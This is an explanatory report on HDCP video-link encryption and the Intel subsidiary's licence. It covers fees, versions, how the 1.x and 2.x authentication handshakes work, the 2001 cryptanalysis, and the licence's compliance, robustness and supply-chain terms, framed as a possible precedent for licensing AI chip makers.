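# HDCP licensing as private regulation of display and chip makers, and whether licences could bind AI chip makers

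## What is HDCP and who signs its licences?

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) is an encryption system for the link between a device that plays video and the screen that shows it. Intel developed it and published version 1.0 in February 2000. Before a disc player, set-top box or computer sends a protected film down an HDMI cable, it checks that the device at the other end holds secret keys from Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP), a wholly owned subsidiary of Intel. It then encrypts the picture so that a device tapping the cable cannot use it. Manufacturers get working keys by signing DCP's licence, which also sets rules for the design of their products.

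Nearly every television, player and graphics chip has HDCP, although no statute requires manufacturers in general to include it. One private company's contract has become a design rule for a worldwide industry. HDCP may therefore be a precedent for AI governance, where a newer question is whether a licence could bind the makers of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models.

### From the disc to the screen

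A film on a Blu-ray disc might pass from the player to an audio-video receiver (the box that drives the loudspeakers) and then to a television. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015), which opened a lawsuit against a Chinese seller of devices that remove HDCP, uses much the same example.

The player is the source. It removes AACS, the encryption that protects films on Blu-ray discs, then authenticates the next device, encrypts the film with HDCP and sends it on. The audio-video receiver, despite its name, is what HDCP calls a repeater. It decrypts the film, encrypts it again and passes it to the television. The television is the HDCP receiver, which decrypts the film and displays it. DCP's technical pages also call this last device a sink, and the licence calls it a presentation device.

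A single source can feed a tree of connected devices. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), the first specification, allows up to seven levels of repeaters and 128 devices in all. Each link needs its own authentication, so connecting an unlicensed television through a licensed repeater does not give it access to protected content.

HDCP covers only this last stretch. A streamed film reaches the home under the streaming service's own encryption, and a file on a hard disk needs some other protection. In its *FAQs*, Digital Content Protection (DCP) distinguishes HDCP from digital rights management (DRM), the systems that determine whether a customer has the right to watch a work. Those systems also trigger HDCP, which the source switches on when content arrives with a flag requiring it. DCP adds that HDCP does not govern whether a DVD or any other content needs the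 flag. Someone who breaks the encryption on a disc and copies the film from there never encounters HDCP. HDCP also cannot stop a camera from filming the screen.

HDCP carries no instructions such as "copy once" or "copy freely", because the video is supposed to end at a display. Copying is banned within the HDCP link, but a viewer may be entitled to record the programme further upstream, before it travels to the television in encrypted form. Evain (2007), in *HDCP*, a paper for the European Broadcasting Union, warned broadcasters not to assume that a programme was marked "copy never" just because HDCP was on.

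### The parties and their agreements

Intel, which the contracts call the "Founder", owns patents on HDCP. The *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), Digital Content Protection's main contract for manufacturers, names DCP as Intel's agent for licensing those patents. The licence covers "necessary claims", meaning patent claims that any product implementing HDCP must infringe. Each manufacturer that signs also promises not to assert its own necessary claims against Intel or the other signatories, with some exceptions for companies that sue first.

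A company that signs the licence in order to make products or components is called an adopter. Its signature also covers its affiliates, meaning companies under common majority ownership. The adopter may use Intel's patents and the copyrights and trade secrets in the specification. It can also order device key sets, the secret numbers its products need to authenticate. In return, it accepts many pages of obligations on design, secrecy and distribution.

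Digital Content Protection's *Licensing* page lists a lighter alternative to the full adopter licence for companies that make HDCP components but neither build complete HDCP products nor buy keys. Distributors can instead sign a reseller agreement, which makes them "HDCP Associates" under the adopter licence. A graphics-chip company that wants to buy keys for its chips has to sign the full adopter licence.

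The published fees are modest for a large manufacturer. FCC's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004), an order of the US communications regulator, lists an annual fee of $15,000 for adopters, plus $1,000 to $5,000 for keys depending on the quantity. DCP told the regulator that it aimed only to recover its costs. It charges nothing per unit sold. Its FAQs now list 10,000 receiver keys at $3,000 and a million at $15,000, or 30 cents and 1.5 cents a key. For sources that use HDCP 2.x, DCP instead charges an annual fee, from $500 for up to 100 units to $20,000 for more than a million. The flat annual fee for adopters is a much greater burden on a small firm than on a large one, but DCP tells small firms that it cannot vary its terms by level of production.

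Film and television companies sign a separate agreement to become content participants. In 2004 they paid $50,000 a year, more than three times the adopter's annual fee, for influence over the system. According to the FCC, a content participant could object to changes that would weaken HDCP's protection and could start the process of revoking a device's keys. As a third-party beneficiary of the adopter's agreement with DCP, it could also ask a court to stop the adopter from selling products that materially broke the rules, even though it had not signed that agreement.

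The 2024 licence keeps that right to sue, but only for an "eligible" content participant. Studios' own agreements also bar them from asserting certain patent and other intellectual-property claims against others in the system. A studio loses eligibility if it or an affiliate has asserted such a claim at any time since September 1999.

System operators are satellite, cable and similar services that sign their own agreement with DCP. Adopters promise not to bring necessary claims against an eligible operator for using HDCP to protect its programmes, but the clause that lets outsiders enforce the adopter licence covers only content participants, such as the studios. DCP's public list of available agreements no longer includes one for system operators. A cable company can still be closely involved in the HDCP system without signing one, because the manufacturers of its set-top boxes sign as adopters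 and the studios write their demands into its programme contracts.

Content owners do not need a licence to require HDCP protection either, according to the complaint by Digital Content Protection (DCP) and Warner Bros. A complaint is one side's account of a dispute, but DCP was describing its own terms, and the point did not help its case. Warner Bros. had signed as a content participant, and it also required HDCP in many of its distribution licences for pay-per-view, video-on-demand and other premium services. A studio that has not signed DCP's agreement can include the same requirement in its distribution licences. It saves the fee but gives up the right to object to changes and to sue adopters. Manufacturers therefore face pressure from more companies than those that have signed with DCP.

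### Versions and licensees

Intel showed a first draft of HDCP at its developer forum in September 1999 and took later drafts to an industry group on copy protection. The chip company Silicon Image contributed to the work. Version 1.0 covered only DVI, a connector for computer monitors. HDCP later expanded to cover HDMI, the usual connector on televisions, and then DisplayPort, its counterpart on computers.

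The 2.x versions form a second family, which uses a new authentication method and standard ciphers instead of the original design. DCP released 2.0 in 2008, before it had finished with 1.x, to cover wireless and network connections. A manufacturer with a 1.x licence can add 2.x by signing the current agreement and an addendum, at no extra licence fee. Most of the dates below come from W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2026), a list that the web's main standards body keeps for browsers and streaming sites. The registry's current editors work at Google and Netflix.

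| Version | Date of specification | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2000 | DVI |
| 1.1 | June 2003 | DVI, HDMI |
| 1.2 | June 2006 | DVI, HDMI |
| 1.3 | December 2006 | DVI, HDMI, DisplayPort, and the lesser-known GVIF and UDI |
| 2.0 | October 2008 | Compatible wired and wireless links, such as Wi-Fi, Ethernet and USB; also WHDI, a wireless video link |
| 1.4 | July 2009 | Wired links, including HDMI |
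| 2.1 | July 2011 | Compatible wired and wireless links, as in 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 2012 to 2015 | HDMI, DisplayPort, USB, MHL (for phones), HDBaseT (video over network cable) |
| 2.3 | 2018 to 2019 | HDMI, DisplayPort, HDBaseT, WHDI |

From 2.2 onwards DCP issued a separate document for each connection, so those versions span several years. The newest version listed in the registry in June 2026 was 2.3. Version 2.2 mattered commercially because, according to DCP and Warner Bros., by the end of 2015 it was the only widely adopted and industry-approved way to protect ultra-high-definition video on its way to a display.

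The number of signatories grew quickly at first. The FCC counted 85 product manufacturers with an HDCP licence in August 2004. By October 2008, *Content Protection for Digital Display Interfaces* (Balogh 2008), written by DCP's then president, Stephen Balogh, reported over a billion HDMI interfaces with HDCP worldwide. The complaint of December 2015 puts the number of licensees at over 550. That total includes resellers and content owners as well as device makers, so it is not directly comparable with the 85 manufacturers of 2004.

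The latest available figure is less precise. In *HDCP 2.2 Pro*, an undated article that looks back on a 2016 product launch, Balogh writes that "more than 500" companies have licensed and implemented HDCP since its introduction, and that over 11 billion keys have been issued. The number of companies may have levelled off, or Balogh may have rounded down.

Several hundred contracts account for billions of devices. They reach more firms than those that sign, because an adopter's signature also covers its affiliates, and a contract factory can build an adopter's products without its own licence. HDMI has a separate licence, which has more signatories and does not include HDCP keys. HDMI Licensing's *HDMI Interface Approaches 5 Billion Consumer Devices* (2016) reports more than 1,700 adopters.

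### A standard, a licence and a law

People often call HDCP a standard, which conflates three separate things. A technical standard describes how devices work together. HDCP's specifications do this, and anyone can download them. They include sample keys for testing, which do not work with commercial equipment.

A licence is permission to use the technology on certain conditions. The first HDCP specification states that implementing it requires a licence from DCP, and refers readers to that licence for further rules on how products must behave and resist tampering. The licence also requires adopters to follow the specification. No licensed player will accept a television built without a licence, even if it follows the published specification exactly. Evain called HDCP a "de facto standard" on the grounds that most manufacturers had taken the licence and were following its rules by contract.

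A law binds companies whether or not they sign a licence, but official approval of a technology can leave them free not to use it. In 2004, an FCC order approved thirteen technologies for protecting digital television broadcasts, including HDCP. The order allowed manufacturers to use HDCP for that purpose but did not require them to.

DCP's licence is a form of private regulation, in which a private body makes rules for a whole industry and enforces them, here through contracts. An ordinary supply contract covers two companies and their goods, whereas DCP offers manufacturers a common set of terms and can amend the technical rules for all of them by giving notice, within limits on cost and compatibility. Digital Content Protection's *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* reports that the company has also had more than 4,000 listings for unauthorised or circumvention devices removed from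 websites, and that lawsuits have followed against sellers who persisted.

The system remains formally voluntary. An adopter can end its licence on 90 days' notice, but must then stop using HDCP and its keys, except during a short period for selling existing stock.

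## How does a device prove that it is licensed?

A disc player tests whether a television holds secret numbers that only DCP should be able to issue, because it has no way to look up whether the television's manufacturer signed DCP's licence. HDCP 1.x does this with little more than addition, while HDCP 2.x uses signed certificates and standard cryptography.

### The handshake in HDCP 1.x

DCP gives each device a device key set with a public part and a secret part. The public part is the device identifier, a string of 40 binary digits with exactly 20 ones. There are about 138 billion such strings, enough for every source to have its own and every receiver to have its own. The secret part is a list of 40 keys, one for each position in an identifier. Each key is a number of 56 binary digits.

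The first specification, from Intel, describes an exchange between the two devices, often called a handshake:

1. The source sends its identifier to the receiver, along with a random number of 64 bits.
2. The receiver replies with its own identifier and one extra bit, which indicates whether it is a repeater. The source rejects any identifier that does not have 20 ones, or that is on DCP's list of revoked devices.
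3. Each device takes the other's identifier, notes where the ones are, and adds up its own secret keys at those 20 positions. It keeps only the last 56 bits of the total (in mathematical terms, it adds modulo 2^56).
4. Each device feeds its total and the random number into HDCP's cipher, which produces a session key and a 16-bit check value.
5. The receiver has 100 milliseconds to make its check value available. The source reads it and compares it with its own. If they match, the source can encrypt the film and send it.

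If DCP issued both key sets, the two totals are equal. Neither device sends its total over the cable, so an eavesdropper sees two identifiers, a random number and a check value, but not the shared secret.

The same two devices compute the same total every time they connect, because their keys and identifiers never change. The random number gives them a new session key for each connection. It also prevents anyone from passing the check by replaying a genuine television's recorded response.

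Because the check value is only 16 bits long, a device with the wrong total would match by luck about once in 65,000 attempts, but later checks would expose it. The two devices compute a new encryption key for every frame of video and a new check value every 128 frames. The source compares check values about every two seconds, and if a comparison fails for any reason, it treats the link as unauthenticated.

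When the receiver is a repeater, the source also needs to know what is connected beyond it. The repeater collects the identifiers of the devices it has authenticated and passes the list back towards the source. It also sends a short digest calculated from the list and a secret number produced in the handshake. The source repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone who altered the list in transit could not produce a matching digest, because they would not have the secret number.

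Only the source compares check values. But a source without issued keys would compute a different total from the receiver's, so a licensed television could not decrypt its encrypted video. Such a source can still send unencrypted video, such as a computer's desktop.

### Why the two totals match

DCP's secret in HDCP 1.x is a matrix, or table of numbers, with 40 rows and 40 columns. A matrix with three of each is enough to show how it works. Suppose its rows are (1, 2, 3), (2, 5, 4) and (3, 4, 6). This matrix is symmetric, meaning that the number in row 1, column 3 equals the number in row 3, column 1, and likewise for every other such pair.

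DCP makes a device's keys by adding the columns at the positions where the device's identifier has ones. Device A has the identifier (1, 1, 0), so DCP adds the first two columns, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 5, 4), and issues the keys (3, 7, 7). Device B has the identifier (0, 1, 1), so DCP adds the last two columns and issues (5, 9, 10). When A and B connect, each device adds its own keys at the positions where the other's identifier has ones.

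| Device | Public identifier | Secret keys | Keys it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 7, 7) | Second and third, where B has ones | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | (5, 9, 10) | First and second, where A has ones | 5 + 9 = 14 |

The totals match because A and B add the same four numbers from the matrix in a different order. A's second key is 2 + 5 and its third is 3 + 4. B's first key is 2 + 3 and its second is 5 + 4. A's four numbers come from rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 2, while B's come from rows 1 and 2 and columns 2 and 3. These two blocks mirror each other across the matrix's diagonal, so in a symmetric matrix they contain the same numbers.

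In matrix notation, if M is DCP's matrix and a and b are the two identifiers, A's keys are Ma and B's are Mb. A calculates bᵀMa and B calculates aᵀMb. These two results are equal for every a and b when M is symmetric. If DCP changed only the 3 in the bottom left corner to an 8, A's third key would become 12 and its total 19, while B's total would stay at 14.

The matrix must be symmetric only if every device has to be able to pair with every other. Since protected video always travels from a source to a receiver, DCP could also use an asymmetric matrix, adding columns to make source keys and rows to make receiver keys, and the two devices' totals would still match.

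Suppose an unlicensed manufacturer builds device C. It picks the identifier (1, 0, 1) and, having no keys from DCP, makes up (4, 4, 4). When C connects to A, A adds its first and third keys and gets 3 + 7 = 10. C adds its first and second and gets 4 + 4 = 8, so the handshake fails. The right keys for C's identifier are (4, 6, 9), which would have given 10, but the manufacturer can't work them out without the matrix. *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that in the real system, too, only the licensing authority can turn an identifier into working keys, because only the authority is supposed to have the master secret.

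Copying a licensed television's public identifier does not help either, because the keys that go with it stay inside the television. C could guess the right total in the toy example, but the real system has 2^56 possible totals, or about 72 quadrillion.

### The 2001 cryptanalysis

The handshake is cheap to build because it relies on addition, but this also makes it linear. Every key is a sum of numbers from DCP's matrix, so each device's key set contains some information about the matrix. In November 2001, *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, showed that the key sets of about 40 devices together contain all of that information.

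The exact number of devices needed to recover the secret depends on their identifiers, since some sets of devices provide overlapping information. In the paper's simulations, 40 random identifiers were enough about 30% of the time, and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. Recovering the secret from a sufficient set would take a few seconds on a desktop computer.

DCP kept its method of generating keys secret, but this gave no protection. Crosby and colleagues proved, using only the published handshake, that every method compatible with that handshake has the same weakness.

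Anyone who recovers the matrix can, like DCP, issue a valid key set for any identifier, even for a product whose maker never signed a licence. They can also work out any existing device's secret keys from its public identifier, then impersonate the device or decrypt the video sent to it. Revoking keys becomes much less useful, because a maker of unlicensed equipment can always switch to identifiers that are not yet on the revocation list. A successful handshake therefore no longer shows that a device's keys came from DCP. All of this became possible in practice in 2010, when the master key leaked.

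The cryptanalysis also means that a licensee could reconstruct DCP's secret from the keys it bought. Doing so would take about 40 key pairs, and the paper cites a price of $16,000 for 10,000. In the paper's words, DCP "sells a large portion of its master secret to every HDCP licensee". The cryptography could keep the secret from outsiders who had no keys, but to protect it from licensees, DCP had to rely on the confidentiality terms in their contracts and on their interest in keeping the system going.

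The designers chose such a weak scheme because, they told the researchers, HDCP had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a digital circuit. That left little room for conventional public-key cryptography. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design would take somewhat under 30,000 gates. They also pointed out that HDCP closely resembles a scheme that the cryptographer Rolf Blom published in the early 1980s. Blom recognised from the start that users could break his scheme by pooling their keys.

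Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) argues that HDCP's designers probably knew they were giving up security. HDCP's structure is very similar to offline Diffie-Hellman, a well-known method by which two devices combine public and private values to reach a shared secret, but HDCP uses simpler mathematics in place of the part that makes Diffie-Hellman hard to break. The post suggests that the designers wanted something like the stronger method but could not fit it within their limit on logic gates. For scale, a leading microprocessor of 2001 had tens of millions of gates.

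That comparison makes the alternative look slightly easier than it would have been. A chip for a cheap monitor is simpler than a leading microprocessor, and Diffie-Hellman alone would not have proved that a device was licensed. Anyone can generate a working pair of values for it, so DCP would also have had to sign each licensed device's public value. Still, the extra circuitry was affordable enough for DCP to require public-key cryptography in the next generation of HDCP.

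Film companies and manufacturers went ahead with HDCP despite the paper, even though the system's main weakness had been public since 2001. In 2006 Princeton CITP found no sign that the paper had changed Hollywood's plans for high-definition television, and predicted that publication of the master secret was "virtually certain" within a few years.

### What changed in HDCP 2.x

The second generation replaced the matrix with a certificate for each receiver. Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2008), the specification for version 2.0, relies on RSA, a standard public-key system. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public half of an RSA key, but only the holder of the private half can decrypt it. The holder can also use the private half to produce digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public half.

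DCP issues each receiver with its own 1024-bit RSA key pair and a certificate. The certificate contains the receiver's identifier (still 40 bits, 20 of them ones), its public key and DCP's signature over both. Every source contains DCP's public key, which it uses to check the signature.

The source starts the handshake by sending a random number, and the receiver replies with its certificate. A valid signature shows that DCP issued the certificate, but not that it belongs to this receiver, since the certificate is public and anyone could copy it. The source therefore creates a random 128-bit master key, encrypts it with the public key in the certificate and sends it to the receiver. The receiver decrypts it with its private key and uses the master key to calculate a check value, which must reach the source within one second. A device with a copied certificate but no private key cannot calculate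 the right value.

RSA calculations are slow on a television's modest chip. After the first successful handshake, the source can store the master key with the receiver's identifier. This step, called pairing in the specification, lets the two devices skip the RSA calculations when they next connect. The receiver then has 200 milliseconds to answer instead of a second.

The source then runs a locality check to test whether the receiver is nearby. Version 2.0 was meant to work over home networks as well as cables, so its designers wanted to stop people from relaying protected video over the internet to a distant licensed television. The source sends a fresh random number and starts a timer, and the receiver has 7 milliseconds to return a value calculated from that number and the shared secret.

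The check is loose. A signal at the speed of light could travel about 1,000 kilometres and back in 7 milliseconds, so passing the check does not prove that the two devices are in the same house, although delays in real equipment make the practical range much shorter. Version 2.0 allowed three attempts, while the specification for version 2.2, Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012), allows up to 1,024.

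Finally, the source generates a random 128-bit session key, encrypts it, sends it to the receiver and starts encrypting the video 200 milliseconds later. The cipher is AES, a widely used public standard. Encryption and decryption also need a secret 128-bit constant, identical in every licensed device, which DCP gives only to adopters.

These changes removed the central weakness of 1.x. An attacker cannot work out DCP's signing key from the keys of 40 receivers, or any larger number, and DCP never has to put the signing key in a product. Someone who extracts the private key from one television can impersonate that television until DCP revokes its identifier, but cannot issue certificates for new televisions. A licensee that holds many genuine keys cannot issue new certificates either.

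HDCP checks sources much less strictly than receivers. Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture*, part of the documentation for a ready-made circuit design, requires the buyer to load a receiver with the shared constant, a private key and a certificate. For a source, Intel lists only the constant. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Reposted* (2012) that an HDCP 2 source does not authenticate itself, so anyone can start a handshake with a licensed television. But an unlicensed source lacks the constant, so the television cannot decrypt the video it sends.

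All licensed sources thus depend on the same number. DCP cannot cancel it for one manufacturer without cancelling it for everyone, and a leak from any one product would let unlicensed sources work. Even after a leak, an unlicensed television would still lack a certificate. The shared number may also explain why DCP charges an annual fee for 2.x sources, since it has no individual keys to sell for them.

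A chip maker can obtain a complete HDCP circuit design from a supplier such as Intel, but the circuit still needs production keys issued by DCP.

Although the new handshake used standard cryptography, Green reported flaws in the pairing and locality steps of version 2.1, and DCP corrected both in version 2.2. According to *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3*, an article by the chip-design supplier Synopsys, in July 2021 DCP required a further correction to the locality check in sources and gave suppliers up to 18 months to comply. During that period, suppliers could still have older designs certified under the old rules.

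### Holding keys and obeying the licence

DCP's specifications define an "authorized device" as one that is permitted access to protected video. A source runs the handshake to check whether a receiver qualifies. A receiver that passes holds keys that DCP issued or, in HDCP 1.x, keys that someone else made with DCP's leaked secret, but it does not necessarily follow the licence.

The licence's compliance rules cover what a product may do with protected video, and its robustness rules cover how hard the product must be to tamper with. Neither handshake tests whether a product meets these rules.

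If a licensed manufacturer built a television that decrypted a film and then passed an unencrypted copy to a recorder, the player would still send the film, because the television has genuine keys and its check values would be correct. A box containing keys extracted from a genuine television would also pass, at least until DCP revoked those keys. No message in the handshake describes the device's other outputs or the software it is running.

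The same limit applies to a repeater, even though it reports which devices are connected to it. The digest protects this list against changes on the cable. But the repeater compiles the list and has the secret number needed for the digest, so it could be made to leave a device out and still produce a digest that the source would accept.

The handshake also does not test how well a device protects its keys. Intel's *F-Tile DisplayPort IP Design Example User Guide* describes a design that performs all its HDCP calculations in hardware and keeps private keys and session keys inaccessible from outside. A chip that left the same keys in readable memory would still pass the handshake. The source would send it the film, and DCP would have to rely on the licence to make the manufacturer protect the keys.

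## What does a manufacturer agree to?

The HDCP handshake shows only that a device holds valid keys, so Digital Content Protection (DCP) governs the rest of the device's design through a licence, last revised on March 15, 2024. The licence has twelve main clauses, followed by exhibits on fees and procedures (Exhibit A), secrecy (B), compliance (C) and robustness (D). Companies that make HDCP 2.x products also sign an addendum, which replaces some of these terms and adds others.

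Much of the text is old. The definitions are almost word for word the same as in Digital Content Protection's version of August 2007. The main clauses still define the HDCP specification as release 1.1, from 2003, together with any later amendments.

### The grant and its price

Clause 2.1 gives the adopter a worldwide, non-exclusive licence to make and sell products that use HDCP. The adopter cannot grant sublicences.

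The permission covers only a "Licensed Product", which clause 1.40 defines as one that implements the specification and meets both the compliance rules and the robustness rules. An adopter that sells a television that breaks those rules has breached its contract and may also be infringing Intel's patents. Digital Content Protection warns licensees that signing the agreement does not automatically authorise their products.

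The table shows what the annual fee and the keys together cost a manufacturer that uses one key set per device.

| Devices made in a year | Annual fee | Key sets | Total | Cost per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 | $1.80 |
| 100,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 | 22.5 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | 3 cents |

The smallest of these manufacturers pays 60 times as much per device as the largest, though even $1.80 is a small part of the price of a television. Under Exhibit C, a 1.x repeater must have one key set for its input and another for each output, so an audio-video receiver with two outputs uses three. At a million units, this doubles the cost to 6 cents per receiver. These figures exclude engineering and testing.

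The annual fee has not changed since the FCC recorded it in 2004, but keys have become more expensive. Clause 4.2 of the contract limits any rise in the annual fee to the increase in DCP's own costs, while clause 4.3 lets DCP change the price of keys on 90 days' notice without that limit.

### The promise not to assert patents

In clause 2.2, each company that signs promises not to assert its "necessary claims", meaning patent claims on unavoidable steps in HDCP, against Intel or the other adopters, and it gains protection from theirs. Without this promise, a company with such a patent could demand royalties from every rival or try to keep them off the market. Under the 2.x addendum, the promise to a fellow adopter depends on a matching promise in return.

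Most companies that sign probably give up little of their patent portfolio, because clause 1.43 defines "necessary claims" narrowly. The definition excludes patent claims on HDMI, chip manufacturing, operating systems, networking and tamper resistance.

A patent holder that never signed can still sue an adopter, and DCP gives no warranty that HDCP is free of other people's patents. Clause 10.3 limits the total liability of DCP and Intel to the annual fee the adopter paid over the preceding year, which is $15,000.

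Leaving the system does not release a company from its promise, because clause 9.3 keeps clause 2.2 in force after the agreement ends. Under clause 2.4, however, the promise lapses for future products if DCP ends the agreement for its own convenience or because it is giving up the licensing business.

### What a product may do with a film

The compliance rules in Exhibit C apply only to "HDCP content", meaning video or sound that a source has encrypted with HDCP, even after another device has decrypted it. A television may record an ordinary broadcast from its own aerial, for example, because that programme never travelled over an HDCP link.

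A receiver may not copy a protected film. It may hold parts of the film in temporary memory to process the picture, show one picture inside another or freeze a frame, but only as long as the task takes. It may not send the video to an analogue output, where a recorder could capture it unencrypted, or to a digital output unless it is also a repeater. A repeater may not copy the film or send it to an analogue output either, and it must encrypt the film again, normally with HDCP, before passing it on.

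The rules are looser for sound than for video, so owners can still connect ordinary loudspeakers. An HDCP 1.x television may output a film's soundtrack in analogue form, or in digital form at up to 48,000 samples a second and 16 bits per channel. The 2.x addendum removes these limits on digital sound.

Exhibit C requires much less of sources. It does not cover a disc player's analogue output, because the film has not yet gone through HDCP when it reaches that output. Any restriction there has to come from an upstream licence, such as the one for Blu-ray's encryption. A source's main duty is to report to the system that supplies the film whether HDCP encryption is working on all the relevant outputs, whether any connected device is on the revocation list, and whether the source has processed any new list it received. Under the 2.x addendum, the source must also pass on the identifiers of all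 connected receivers and repeaters if that system requests them.

A graphics-chip company therefore faces fewer limits than a television company on what its product does with video, but it must still protect the keys and the video against tampering.

### How hard a product must be to tamper with

The robustness rules in Exhibit D require a design that will "effectively frustrate" attempts to defeat the protection or find the keys. A product may not let anyone turn off the protection or expose a decrypted film through a switch, a jumper, a wire that can be cut, a service menu or a remote-control function. Inside a receiver or repeater, decrypted video must not travel over any connection designed for owners to upgrade or access, such as an expansion slot.

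Software must disguise how it works and check itself for changes, so that a modified copy stops authenticating or decrypting. Hardware can keep the keys in circuitry that nobody can reasonably read. It must also be designed so that swapping a part carries a serious risk of leaving the product unable to play protected content. Exhibit D suggests soldering a component in place instead of using a socket.

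DCP defines how strong a product's protection must be by the tools an attacker would need to break it, so no product has to be unbreakable. The 2.x addendum sets a higher standard for what it calls "core functions", which include encrypting and decrypting video and handling the most important keys.

| Attacker's tools | HDCP 1.x products | Core functions of 2.x products |
|---|---|---|
| Screwdrivers, jumpers, clips, soldering irons | Must not be enough | Must not be enough |
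| Widely available debuggers, decompilers and memory-chip readers | Must not be enough | Must not be enough |
| Professional software for reverse engineering | May succeed only with difficulty | Must not be enough |
| Professional hardware, such as logic analysers and equipment for taking chips apart | May succeed only with difficulty | May succeed only with difficulty |

Both sets of rules exclude circumvention devices, which are products made specifically to get around HDCP, so a television does not fail the test merely because someone sells a box that strips the encryption from its input. Under the addendum, however, widespread consumer use of such a box may be a reason to reconsider whether a design is still adequate.

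Phrases such as "only with difficulty" and "at a reasonable price" are open to argument, since the contract gives no number of hours or dollars. They also let the standard rise over time without DCP having to amend anything. A tool that only a laboratory could afford when a chip was designed may later become cheap. If a product would no longer pass because of such a change, and the manufacturer has notice or knowledge of the change, it has 18 months to stop distributing the product.

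The 2.x addendum also requires manufacturers to build the stronger protection by running core functions in a "hardened execution environment", where the hardware prevents other software from reading the keys or the decrypted film. That environment must depend on a hardware root of trust, a small set of security functions built into the chip that other parts of the system can rely on. For example, the root of trust can check the signature on the chip's software each time the device starts, before that software runs. If someone has changed the software, the core functions should fail.

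A receiver's private key must also belong to one device only. The manufacturer can do this by encrypting it with another key that is unique to that chip, so a copy of the memory would be useless in a different television. The addendum also bans active debug ports that would let someone defeat the protection, including the JTAG ports that engineers use to examine and control a chip during testing.

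The stricter rules apply to much more than the circuit that drives the HDMI socket. In a phone or television where one large chip handles most functions, they affect how that chip starts up, divides its memory and allows testing.

### Keeping the keys secret

DCP sends all its most sensitive material for an adopter to one named employee of that company. Exhibit B requires the company to store this material in a secure location and record each visit or login. Only people with an "absolute need to know" may have access, and the company must give DCP their names in writing beforehand. The company must protect electronic copies with both a password and encryption.

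Exhibit B also bans reverse engineering and cryptographic analysis of the confidential material. DCP relies on this ban to stop HDCP 1.x manufacturers from working out its master secret from the keys they buy.

The duty of secrecy lasts until three years after the last commercial use of HDCP, or until the last copyright in any HDCP-protected content expires, whichever is later. Copyright in recent films could last for most of another century.

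### Duties along the supply chain

A television company often buys an HDCP chip instead of designing one. The contract calls such a chip a "Licensed Component", a part that uses HDCP but is not a complete, compliant product. Under clause 3.2, an adopter may generally supply these components only to other adopters, to HDCP Associates such as licensed distributors, or to Intel. Just before delivery, the chip maker must verify that the customer has a licence, and must have no reason to doubt it. It does not have to check what the customer builds with the chip.

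This rule makes each chip maker help enforce the licensing system. A television company cannot legitimately buy most HDCP chips until it signs with DCP.

Clause 3.2.2 makes an exception for components designed only for sources and for use with other such components. The adopter can sell these in any commercially reasonable way. The definition seems to fit a graphics card that a customer buys to build a computer at home. Finished products can also go to anyone. A manufacturer may also sell a product with HDCP switched off and no keys inside, then activate HDCP later through an update.

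An adopter can hire outside factories, but clause 2.5 makes the adopter fully responsible for what those factories do. A factory that needs to see confidential material must either be an adopter or sign a secrecy agreement. DCP and the content participants can enforce that agreement directly against the factory, although neither is a party to it.

The addendum tightens these controls for 2.x chips that already contain keys. Chip makers may sell them only to other adopters, never to distributors. They must record which company received each chip, in enough detail to trace its receiver ID. Failure to keep these records is a material breach, and chip makers must hold them for three years and give them to DCP on request.

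If an illegal converter contains the keys of a genuine television, DCP can look up which chip maker bought those keys, and the chip maker's records should show which television company bought the chip. The tracing stops there, because the addendum does not require a record of which shop or household received the television. Clause 6.1 also forbids adopters to use keys or identifiers to identify people, or to help anyone collect information about individuals or their devices.

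### How DCP checks compliance

Exhibit D requires a manufacturer to carry out its own tests and analyses, but the manufacturer does not need DCP's approval before it puts a product on sale. The exhibit includes a checklist of 19 questions for the test engineer. Some call for a written explanation, such as how the product protects its keys. Others call for small experiments, in which the engineer searches the product's software for device keys to confirm that none can be found, or alters a random byte in the program that contains the HDCP functions and confirms that it no longer works. DCP "strongly recommends" completing the checklist, but the contract does not require the manufacturer to submit it.

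DCP also publishes procedures for testing the handshake in its *HDCP Specification Compliance Test Specification* (2006), written for version 1.2. The tester connects the product to equipment that imitates sources, receivers and repeaters, runs normal handshakes, and introduces deliberate errors, such as a wrong check value or too many connected devices. The product passes or fails according to how it reacts. The tests do not establish whether a product meets the compliance and robustness rules, and DCP states that passing earns no certification or endorsement.

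These tests are also optional. Digital Content Protection's *How is HDCP implemented?* explains that devices must comply with the specification but the licence does not require any specific testing. DCP's laboratory charges nothing if someone from the manufacturer comes with the device, and $1,500 to $2,500 if the manufacturer ships it. Products that pass at an authorised test centre can appear on DCP's website.

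Other private licensors are stricter. CI Plus LLP's *CI Plus Device Interim License Agreement* (2025) covers pay-television modules and the devices that accept them. It provides for registration of device types and for test results from an outside partner, and CI Plus LLP can later declare a registration void. DCP could in principle have put similar conditions in its own contract.

DCP has several ways to investigate a product once it is on the market. Clause 11.2 lets DCP audit an adopter's books at its own expense, but only to check sales of components and the payment of fees. Under clause 11.3, DCP can buy products in shops, request a sample and obtain the service manual for each model under a non-disclosure agreement. The clause does not permit DCP to decompile a product's software, which makes it hard to confirm that the software protects the keys.

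If a film company that qualifies as an eligible content participant reasonably believes that a product breaks the robustness rules, it can ask the manufacturer to give an independent expert detailed information about the design. The film company pays for the inspection. The manufacturer may refuse, and the contract states that nobody may draw an adverse conclusion from the refusal. Even when the manufacturer agrees, film companies can normally use this procedure only once for each model or software version, though they can use it again if the manufacturer revises the product to fix an alleged fault.

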